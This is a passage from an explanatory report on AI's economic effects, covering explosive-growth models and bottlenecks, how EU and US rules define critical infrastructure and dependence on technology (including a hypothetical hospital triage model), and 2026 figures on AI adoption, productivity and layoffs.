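Machines could also speed up growth by doing ordinary work. Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is starting to become a general-purpose technology and could also become a "revolutionary technology". He expects it to become revolutionary if it eventually replaces human labour in most domains, and thinks the closest parallels would be the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

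Garfinkel's test depends on who does the work, so it does not require any particular growth rate. It resembles Karnofsky's test of whether AI could do most of the world's jobs at a reasonable cost, but it is met only once AI has actually taken over the work. Garfinkel stresses that people have usually adopted general-purpose technologies gradually and at different times in different places, so AI could meet Karnofsky's test many years before it meets Garfinkel's.

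Replacing labour can raise growth because output is no longer limited by the number of workers. If a factory keeps buying machines but hires no one, each new machine adds less, because the same workers have more machines to run. If machines can run the factory on their own, twice as many machines can produce twice as much. Suppose machines worth 100 produce output worth 100 each year. Their owners invest 35 of it in new machines, and wear and tear costs them 5. The next year they have machines worth 130, which produce 130, so output has grown by 30%.

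This economy grows by 30 per cent a year, which puts it on the edge of Davidson's threshold, although its technology never improves. Its output rises exactly as fast as the capital that produces it, so its total factor productivity does not grow and it would fail Brynjolfsson and colleagues' test. An economy can therefore cross Davidson's threshold purely by accumulating machines, but it can cross a productivity threshold only by improving how well it uses them.

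Growth this fast requires machines that are cheap as well as capable. The example optimistically assumes that they would pay for themselves in about a year, including the cost of the land, energy and raw materials they needed. If they produced only 40 a year for every 100 of capital, with the same 35 per cent of output invested and the same wear, growth would be 9 per cent.

### Bottlenecks

Garfinkel's definition requires AI to take over "most" domains, and the ones that remain could limit growth severely. Ruan summarises a 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which the effect of automation depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. A simple case shows why. Suppose producing a building requires two equally important tasks, design and construction, and total output is the harmonic mean of what people achieve in each:

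total = 2 / (1/design + 1/construction)

If design and construction both start at 1, the total is 1. If AI makes design ten times as productive, the total rises only to 1.8. Even with unlimited design, the total can't exceed 2, because each building still has to be constructed. If moving all the designers to construction doubles its output, that ceiling rises to 4.

The formula assumes that the tasks are poor substitutes for each other. If better design could fully make up for a lack of construction, unlimited design would produce unlimited buildings. In practice, tasks can often partly substitute for each other, since a clever design can save labour and materials but cannot eliminate the need for them.

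With more tasks of equal importance, the same formula limits the growth in output to a factor of 1 divided by the share of tasks that machines cannot do. Automating 90 per cent of tasks could raise output at most tenfold, and automating 99 per cent at most a hundredfold. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the limit more than automating all the earlier ones. A technology could meet Garfinkel's description by taking over 60 per cent of work, yet raise output to no more than 2.5 times its previous level.

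Bottlenecks limit how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could start. An economy that could grow no more than tenfold could still, in principle, grow by 30 per cent a year for eight years, which would make it about eight times as large. It would meet Davidson's threshold even if the growth turned out to be a one-time rise in the level of output. Such a rise would still be enormous, so bottlenecks are not a reason to expect little change.

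The same reasoning applies to research. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek cite a 2025 paper by Ben Jones on what would slow invention even if AI supplied unlimited intelligence. Researchers would still have to run physical experiments, regulators would still have to approve products, and people would still have to adopt them. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, designing it instantly shortens the process from ten years to eight. Jones concludes that AI that can do a broad range of research tasks matters more than AI that is superhuman at a few.

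Bottlenecks can shift, however, when people reorganise their work. Electric motors helped factories much more once manufacturers removed the shafts that limited where machines could stand. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that Jones's analysis may not fully capture how algorithms could change scientific practice, for instance by turning researchers' hunches into testable hypotheses. Better simulations might also let researchers skip some experiments. How much waiting they could eliminate is an open question, and the answer probably varies a great deal with how much a field depends on laboratories or patients, as medicine does and mathematics does not.

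Economists have not settled the dispute. Ruan reports that in 2026 papers, Charles Jones contrasted a future of explosive growth with one in which bottlenecks limit growth, and Davidson identified the demanding conditions under which automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Ruan concludes that the results of such models depend heavily on their assumptions. In his 2021 report, Davidson called explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. He found the objections only partly convincing, including the one that no sector of the economy had shown such growth.

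### When AI does part of AI research

AI research is the first place to look for the loop between better machines and more research, because the machines it produces can work on their own successors. How much AI would speed up that research depends partly on how much of the work it can do.

That share is hard to define because it depends on what counts as research. AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people still decided what the code should do and whether the results meant anything.

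Even if AI does a substantial share of the work, research may speed up only modestly. If AI did a quarter of a fixed research programme instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the programme would finish about 1.33 times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent, it could finish ten times as fast. But the programme at an AI company is not fixed. Some of what AI does may be extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, in which case people are still doing as much as before and the total amount of work has grown.

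Neither calculation includes the computing power needed for experiments, which people and AI systems have to share. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips would have to leave most of them untested. The research effort S in the growth equation also covers the whole economy, from crop breeding to engine design. Faster work at AI companies would raise S substantially only once researchers in other fields could use the resulting systems, and many of those researchers would still have to wait for a harvest or an engine test.

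## When a part of society is critical and when it depends on a technology

The ability of a hospital, bank or ministry to carry on without a particular technology depends on whether its work is critical and whether that work relies on the technology. Growth figures do not measure this ability. Settling payments between banks was already critical before computers existed, when clerks did it in paper ledgers. It came to depend on computers only later, as banks gave up the clerks and ledgers that could have taken over from the computers.

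### Official definitions of what is critical

Since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Any one of these effects is enough, so an early-warning radar would qualify because of its importance to security alone. A power grid would meet all three criteria.

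The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities, available on EUR-Lex, defines a service as essential if it is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Critical infrastructure is any facility, network or system necessary to provide an essential service. A company or public body becomes a critical entity only when a national government identifies it as one. It must provide an essential service and have its infrastructure in that country, and an incident there must be one that could cause significant disruption.

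To judge how significant the disruption would be, governments consider six factors:

- how many people use the service
- how far other sectors depend on it
- how severe the harm would be and how long it would last
- the entity's market share
- the area an incident could affect
- whether people have alternatives

The directive sets no common thresholds for these factors and does not rank them, although they can conflict. For example, a water company with 5,000 customers on a remote island has few users and a tiny market share, but its customers have no other supplier. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities.

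The directive covers sectors such as energy, transport, banking and drinking water. The recitals in the Council of the EU's text emphasise that these sectors increasingly depend on one another. The directive does not apply to public bodies that work in defence, national security or law enforcement, and its definition of public administration excludes courts, parliaments and central banks. These bodies are clearly important, but national governments keep responsibility for defence and public order, so EU law leaves much of that work to them. An official list of critical entities therefore depends partly on who has the authority to write it.

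### High-risk uses of AI

*Annex III* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes courts and police forces, which the directive on critical entities leaves out.

Whether an AI system in one of these areas is high-risk depends on its intended use. A system that helps a judge interpret the law is on the list, but one that only books courtrooms is not.

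For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lawmakers narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance will not automatically face the high-risk rules if a malfunction would not endanger health or safety. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission had already published draft guidelines on 19 May. Under the draft, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. A model that only optimises the flow of electricity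 could therefore fall outside the rules even if the grid's operators no longer knew how to work without it.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them, as summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

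Annex III mostly concerns the harm an AI system could do to people while in use, such as wrongly refusing someone a benefit. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, although most employers could go back to reading applications themselves. The list identifies important decisions but does not show whether anyone depends on AI to make them.

### Critical technologies in the United States

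American officials also call some technologies "critical." A law signed in 1989 defined critical technologies as those the country must develop for its long-term national security or economic prosperity, according to *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* by the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA). That definition omits public health. NNCTA, a one-year pilot project on how analysis could guide technology policy, found that the United States has no operational definition of criticality, so policymakers still lack a method for deciding whether a particular technology qualifies.

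Government bodies write lists instead. The network compared three from 2022 and 2023: one for the whole federal government, one from the Department of Defense and one in the CHIPS and Science Act. The lists overlapped substantially in 11 of the comparison's 18 rows, and all three included AI. This agreement is only weak evidence that the method is sound, because the network found that such lists had often done little more than reflect the interests of those involved.

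The network's definition covers three missions, which NNCTA's *Appendix 3A* describes in more detail. A technology critical to national security can contribute greatly, now or in the future, to weapons, intelligence or communications. One critical to economic well-being is central to sustaining output, productivity and an advantage in world markets. One critical to social well-being supports things like education, equal opportunity and public health.

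Lists of critical technologies differ from definitions of critical infrastructure because they include technologies that nobody relies on yet. Hypersonic weapons appear on two of the three lists, but shops would open and trains would run as usual without them. A payroll system will never appear on such a list, yet its failure could leave thousands of people unpaid. The technology lists help a government decide what to develop, while the infrastructure definitions help it decide what to protect. A separate literature on strategic assets covers which technologies deserve a state's attention because of rivalry with other states.

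### How the EU identifies critical suppliers

The most exact official test of dependence is in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which aims to keep financial firms running when their technology fails. Article 31 lets European supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical on four grounds: the effect its failure would have, the importance of the firms that rely on it, how much they rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

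The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these grounds into a procedure with two steps. The first is mostly counting:

- **Effect of failure.** The supplier must serve at least 10 per cent of the firms in some category, such as insurers, and its customers must hold at least 10 per cent of that category's assets.
- **Importance of the customers.** It must serve at least one bank of global importance, three banks of national importance, or one such bank with an especially high score. It must also serve at least one systemic market institution, such as a clearing house, or three other systemic firms.
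- **Critical functions.** This has no separate number, because the other counts include only services that support critical or important functions.
- **Substitutability.** For at least 10 per cent of the firms in some category, no other supplier must have the capacity to take over, or moving the service elsewhere must be highly difficult.

A supplier that passes all of these goes on to the second step, where supervisors use their judgement. They consider how badly customers would suffer if the service stopped, whether the supplier depends on the same subcontractors, whether its important customers also depend on one another, and whether real alternatives exist.

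The thresholds make suppliers with many customers more likely to be designated. Suppose a category has 200 firms and other suppliers have enough capacity to take over. A supplier with 20 customers in the category meets the substitutability test for that category only if all 20 would find it highly difficult to move, while a supplier with 80 meets it if just a quarter of them would.

Counting each supplier separately can also miss dependence on the technology as a whole. If 11 suppliers each served 9 per cent of the firms in a category, 99 per cent of the firms could depend on the same kind of service without any supplier reaching the threshold in that category. The regulation partly addresses this by having supervisors assess subcontractors too, so a data-centre company that rented space to all 11 suppliers could qualify.

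The supervisors announced their first designations on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they used registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, and they let suppliers respond before the final decision. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) counts 19 designated companies, including cloud, data-centre and network providers and financial technology specialists. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them.

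Designation lets the supervisors examine how these companies manage risk, but it does not make the companies easier to replace. Supervisors may also have limited control over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries, according to Clancy and Pielichata (2026) in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under DORA.

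Britain has a similar scheme. In November 2026 the Treasury named five more critical suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

The first EU list contained no company that mainly develops AI models, but Seyfferth (2026) reports in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* that European supervisors expect DORA to bring AI companies under direct oversight.

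### Counting the users of an AI model

The AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu), a model is presumed to belong to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model individually, using criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these criteria concern properties of the model itself, such as its size, training data and abilities.

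One criterion is a model's reach. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission also considers the number of registered end-users.

This figure is easy to check but is a poor measure of dependence. A model that 10,000 restaurants used to write menus would meet the criterion, while one that 30 electricity companies needed to keep the power on would not meet it through those customers alone. DORA avoids this problem by counting only customers who use a service for critical or important functions.

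The word "systemic" also means different things in the two fields. In finance it usually refers to a collapse that spreads through connected institutions. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) points out that in the AI Act it instead refers to large-scale harm to society. A model could therefore pose a systemic risk under the AI Act, for instance by helping people make weapons, even if no essential service relied on it.

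### How large technical systems gain momentum

These official tests measure dependence at one moment. The historian Thomas Hughes studied how it builds up. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he traced the growth of electricity supply from Thomas Edison's first stations to regional networks. He called such a network a large technical system. It includes generators and cables, but also utilities, banks, engineering schools and laws, and people adapt all these parts to fit one another. Vannuccini and Prytkova later applied the concept to AI.

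A system grows unevenly, and its builders concentrate on the parts that hold back the rest. Hughes called these parts "reverse salients", after the military term for a section of a front line that has fallen behind. Edison's direct current was one, because sending it over long distances required too much expensive copper. Alternating current, which transformers can raise to a high voltage for transmission, allowed networks to spread much further.

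As a system grows, it gains what Hughes called momentum. Investors have money in it, engineers have built careers on it, and organisations have reasons to keep it growing in the same direction. Hughes had earlier described an example in the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia by combining gases at very high pressure. After the war the company needed new work for its skilled staff and costly equipment, so it used similar methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with imports, and in 1933 the company's successor, IG Farben, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government.

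Momentum goes further than the lock-in that Arthur modelled, because people with a stake in a system also look for new uses for it. The system can then spread to functions that were already performed well without it. But Hughes believed that a war or an economic crisis could change a system's course.

### The removal test

A simple way to look for dependence is to imagine withdrawing the technology and ask which critical functions would fail. Bekar and colleagues use a similar thought experiment to judge how general-purpose a technology is, treating a lack of close substitutes as a sign of generality. Supervisors apply a version of this test in DORA's second step, when they consider what would happen if a supplier's service stopped.

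A bank could depend heavily on cloud computing without depending much on its supplier. If that supplier fails, the bank may be able to move to another, but if all cloud computing fails, it would need its own computers and people who know how to run them.

How long the technology is gone also matters. A hospital with generators and three days of fuel could manage a one-day power cut but not a week-long one. A payroll office that lost its software might miss the first payday but be paying everyone by hand by the third. A test that covers only the first day would therefore understate how much the hospital depends on grid power and overstate how much the payroll office depends on its software.

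The test's accuracy depends on its assumptions about what people would do without the technology. Managers may believe that staff could return to paper forms even though nobody has used them for years. A real outage, or an exercise in which staff work without the technology, provides better evidence.

### A hospital adopts an AI model

Suppose a hospital first uses an AI model to draft letters to patients. Its doctors write 200 letters a day, and each takes two minutes with the model and eight without it. Without the model, the doctors would spend 20 more hours a day on letters, which would be expensive but would not stop anyone's treatment. The letters matter, but the hospital has an easy substitute for the model.

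The hospital then uses the model in its emergency department for triage, which means deciding who needs treatment first. The nurses can still do this without the model, but they assess 12 patients an hour instead of 20. If 15 patients arrive each hour during the day, losing the model would make the queue grow by 3 an hour, and after eight hours 24 people would be waiting for an assessment. If only 8 arrive each hour at night, the nurses could cope without it, so the department now depends on the model only when it is busy.

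Over the next few years, experienced nurses retire, the hospital stops teaching triage, and managers plan staffing around the model. Eventually nobody can assess patients without it. If the model fails at that point, the queue grows by 15 people an hour and reaches 120 after eight hours. Doctors could treat them in order of arrival, but someone with a heart attack might wait behind someone with a sprained ankle.

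The legal tests capture only part of this change. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of how Annex III applies. Scheduling medical appointments falls outside the part on emergency care, and drafting routine letters presumably does too. Prioritising emergency patients is high-risk, even if the system makes no clinical assessment. A system that does make one may also count as a medical device under separate rules. But the model's classification under Annex III depends on its intended use, so it does not change when the last nurse who can do triage leaves.

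The hospital's status may not change either, because its emergency care was already critical before it bought the model. Under the directive on critical entities, a government would consider whether patients had alternatives, such as another hospital nearby. If every hospital in the region relied on the same model, those alternatives could all disappear at once, and assessing one hospital at a time would not reveal this.

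DORA's substitutability test comes closest to accounting for the loss of the nurses, although it applies only to finance. Its formula counts firms that would find it highly difficult to move a service to another supplier or bring it back in-house. A hospital without trained nurses could not bring triage back in-house. But if it could install a rival model within an hour, it would have little reason to fear losing its supplier and much more reason to fear a fault that affected all such models.

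The hospital's dependence could be severe but still reversible in practice, since the hospital could retrain its nurses given time and money. It could also avoid the problem by having staff work some shifts without the model. Those shifts would be slower, which helps explain why a hospital under pressure might let the skill disappear without anyone deciding to give it up.

### Where the criteria agree and conflict

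The table compares what each official test explicitly considers.

| Test | Importance of the function | Number of users | Effect of failure | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US critical infrastructure | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU critical entities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DORA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Annex III | Yes | No | For safety components | No |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | No | Yes | No | No |
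| NNCTA's three missions | Yes | No | Partly, through supply chains | No |

Nearly all of them consider how important the function is. Only two explicitly consider how easily people could replace what they lost, although this is the main difference between the hospital with trained nurses and the one without them. The number of users is the least reliable of the four signs of dependence, because many people can use a technology when little is at stake, and lives can depend on one that few people use.

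The removal test identifies functions that would fail without a technology, but it does not account for the power a technology gives its users. For example, Annex III includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote. An election would still go ahead without such a system, but using the system might change who wins.

Protecting what is critical for one purpose can also harm what is critical for another. NNCTA describes how American export controls once kept firms from selling banking systems with strong encryption abroad. The controls protected a technology that mattered for security, but they gave European competitors a substantial advantage. Combining security and economic importance into a single score would have hidden the trade-off between the two.

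Some published frameworks put the economy, security and government in one list. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published 55 "national critical functions", which include settling payments, supporting the armed forces and conducting elections. The list has no common test of whether each function depends on a given technology. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* also covers all three areas, and its 13 categories include economy, security, governance and democracy. These categories are kinds of harm that researchers discuss, and the governance category concerns the difficulty of regulating AI rather than the work that governments do.

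None of the frameworks compared here applies a single test of dependence to all three areas. Someone could build one by asking DORA's questions about each function on the American list: who relies on the technology, what would stop without it, and how hard it would be to replace. The main obstacle would be getting the information. European supervisors could identify critical suppliers because financial firms had to record their technology contracts, but armies and intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep theirs secret.

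## Reaching the economy

Economists know much more about how widely firms use a technology than about whether firms could manage without it. They can follow its spread through four stages:

1. Firms try it. Statisticians count how many report any use. A high price can stall this stage, as can an older technology that works well enough.
2. Firms use it regularly. The usual measures are hours of use and the number of tasks or departments involved. Poor training and unreliable results keep use occasional.
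3. Firms reorganise around it. Researchers look for spending on training, equipment and new ways of working. Redesign costs money at once and pays off late, if at all.
4. Output per hour rises across the economy. This may not show in national statistics while the technology is a small part of the economy, or if one firm's gain is another's loss.

### Steam, electricity and information technology

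Steam power spent decades in the early stages of adoption. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2003) reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any. The main obstacle was cost. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870, after better boilers had made high-pressure engines practical.

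The table gives Crafts's estimates of how much steam and information technology added to the annual growth of output per worker or per hour. The total combines the effect of extra equipment with the effect of industry supplying that equipment more efficiently. The figures for steam include railways.

| Technology and period | Extra equipment | Efficiency in supplying it | Total, percentage points a year |
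|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Steam in Britain, 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Steam in Britain, 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Steam in Britain, 1850–70 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Steam in Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Information technology in the United States, 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Information technology in the United States, 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
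| Information technology in the United States, 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 |

*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares steam, electricity and information technology. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. He concludes that information technology was already making a relatively large contribution before 1995. Computers had led economists to talk of a productivity paradox, but Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon.

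The length of these delays depends on the starting date chosen. Companies were selling computers by the early 1950s, so the boom of 1996–2001 came more than 40 years later, a delay similar to electricity's. AI could likewise be dated from the chatbots of 2022 or from research in the 1950s.

Much of the delay arises because new equipment at first accounts for only a small share of national income. Its contribution to growth is roughly that share multiplied by the growth in equipment per worker. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year, but steam engines accounted for only 0.1 per cent of national income, so they added about 0.004 percentage points to growth. Between 1870 and 1910, steam power per worker outside the railways grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but its share of income had reached 2.2 per cent, so it added about 0.09 points, some twenty times as much.

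Crafts's figures leave out spillovers, such as the gains from redesigning factories around a new source of power. The American statistics also adjust prices more fully for improvements in quality, which makes information technology look somewhat stronger relative to steam than it was. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the ranking.

Cost slowed the spread of steam power, but reorganisation was a bigger obstacle for computers. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts, 2003) cites evidence that industries' productivity grew more slowly while they were investing heavily in information technology, and faster a good while later.

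### The productivity J-curve

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) tries to explain why American productivity was growing slowly while AI was advancing quickly. Output per hour grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3 per cent from 2005 to 2016. The paper favours the explanation that firms need years to restructure. It also considers three others: that the technology was a disappointment, that the statistics missed its benefits, or that a few firms captured the gains at the expense of others.

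Restructuring can make productivity appear to fall. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It adopts a new technology and moves 10 of them to redesigning its work for two years, so output falls to 90 units a year. The 10 then return to production, and output rises to 115 units a year.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in production | 100 | 90 | 100 |
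| Workers on redesign | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Units made | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Output per worker, counting redesign as output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Statisticians count the units but not the new way of working, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent and then climbs well above where it started, forming a J on a graph. The later rise overstates the technology's contribution, because part of the rise is a return on the 20 worker-years spent on the redesign. If that investment has to earn 20 per cent a year to cover its cost and wear, its return accounts for 4 of the 15 extra units.

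Across a whole economy the dip would be shallower, because firms do not all start at the same time. If a tenth of such firms began each year, average output per worker would fall from 100 to 99, then to 98, then recover to 99.5 and pass 100 in the fourth year. In an economy that was otherwise growing, this would look like a couple of years of slow growth.

Slow productivity growth fits the J-curve, but it also fits a technology that falls short of expectations. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to find firms spending heavily on redesign and see whether those that finished early became more productive than the others.

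### How many firms use AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about their use of AI since 2023. In September of that year, 3.7 per cent had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent had (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 per cent. It has since reached 25.0 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 40.7 per cent in October 2026.

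That last figure comes from *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), which also reports that the wording has changed again. Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", which it explains was formerly called AI. The new wording may well change some firms' answers, so a jump or fall around that date would be weak evidence of a change in use.

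In the European Union, 20 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 per cent in 2021. Eurostat's figures by country range from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

Other American surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's figure of 18 per cent of firms in late 2025 with a survey from the same period in which about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work. According to TechInformed, a third survey, of senior leaders, implied that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Much of the gap can come from what each survey counts. If 10 firms with 500 employees each use AI and 90 firms with 5 employees each do not, only 10 per cent of firms use it, but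 those firms employ 92 per cent of the workers. The wording of the questions also affects the results, and some executives may overstate adoption to appear up to date.

These figures don't measure how much people use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Hours are becoming a poorer measure of use, however, because someone can now spend five minutes giving an AI agent a job that would have taken all afternoon.

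*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Census Bureau's survey of American firms, found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 per cent, while production, sourcing and distribution were among the least common. About 117,000 businesses answered these questions, a response rate of around 10 per cent, so the results could be biased if firms interested in AI were more likely to reply.

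Few firms seem to have reached the third stage. Two thirds of firms using AI used it only to help people with existing tasks, and 71 per cent of those that had used it to replace tasks had replaced only a small number. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2025) found that informal use was widespread among employees in Germany, and argued that such use can bring little productivity gain when firms do not make the complementary investments.

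Informal use may also explain why the reported benefits of AI are larger in experiments than in ordinary workplaces. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experimenters usually set narrow tasks, tell people to use AI and often train them. At work, people choose when to use it, and only 36 per cent of workers in one survey felt properly trained.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations reported better commercial performance. The J-curve would predict this for firms that reorganise early. But well-run firms may simply adopt AI sooner, and Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was already higher at more productive firms. A better test would follow the same firms before and after they reorganised.

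### Productivity in 2026

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Finance chiefs in another survey were more positive. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, reports that the changes in revenue and staffing these finance chiefs credited to AI imply a labour productivity gain of about 0.6 per cent in 2025 and an expected 1.8 per cent in 2026.

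Revenue is a risky basis for such an estimate. A firm that uses AI to win customers from a competitor earns more, but the industry as a whole may produce no more than before. Since firms use AI most often in sales and marketing, some of the reported gain is probably sales that moved from one firm to another.

National statistics include both winners and losers. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output rose while hours worked stayed the same, as one would expect if AI were doing more of the work. But the Bureau had first estimated the rate at 3.6 per cent, which shows how unreliable a single quarter's figure can be. Compared with a year earlier, productivity was up 2.4 per cent, only slightly above its average growth of 2.2 per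 cent since 1947.

Over the longer period since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, up from 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. AI can hardly explain the early part of that improvement, because so few businesses were using it then.

Building data centres can also raise output per hour before the firms that use AI become any more efficient, because the construction adds to output and the data centres increase the amount of capital per worker. Lichtenberg reports Goldman Sachs figures that put investment in AI hardware in the American national accounts at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 per cent of GDP. Total factor productivity would separate out the extra capital, but the quarterly productivity figures cover only labour productivity.

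Employees have received little of the recent gain. Hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7 per cent over the year, and labour's share of output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI may have contributed, but the statistics do not separate its effect from that of weak hiring or high profits.

### Layoffs and construction jobs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimated that employment in construction linked to data centres was 319,000 above the industry's usual trend. The difference between these figures, 111,000, is not a meaningful estimate of AI's net effect on jobs.

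The layoff count includes only cuts that companies announced and blamed on AI. It misses vacancies that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. It could also include some layoffs that AI didn't cause, since a company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, while announced layoffs average about 5,000 a month. The construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

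The two numbers also concern different things, since builders work on the supply of AI and the layoffs come from its use. A construction boom is evidence that investors expect firms to adopt AI, but it would look much the same if those expectations were wrong.

Announced layoffs have not risen steadily either. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 per cent of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent reported no change. But the survey results count firms rather than jobs, so a large bank and a corner shop count equally.

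Averages can also hide losses among particular groups. A Stanford study from August 2026 found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent below the expected level (described in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). Employers can produce a gap like that by hiring fewer beginners, without laying anyone off.

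Larger cuts may come later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, and that the bank thinks AI could displace one worker in 11. If that pattern holds, a low number of job cuts during a period of growth is weak evidence that jobs are safe. Bonney and colleagues found that job cuts were more common at firms that used AI across many functions and invested in changing their operations, which suggests looking for cuts there first. After accounting for those two factors, they found no significant link between individual workers' use of AI and job cuts.

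### Why forecasts of AI's effect differ tenfold

The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth is among the lowest. According to Haskel's *AI and Productivity* (2025), it implies that AI will add 0.064 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity. Haskel also cites a range of 0.14 to 0.38 points from Gal and colleagues. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked Acemoglu's method in 2024 and found a median of 0.68 points, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24.

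The method starts from the tasks people do at work:

productivity gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × cost saving

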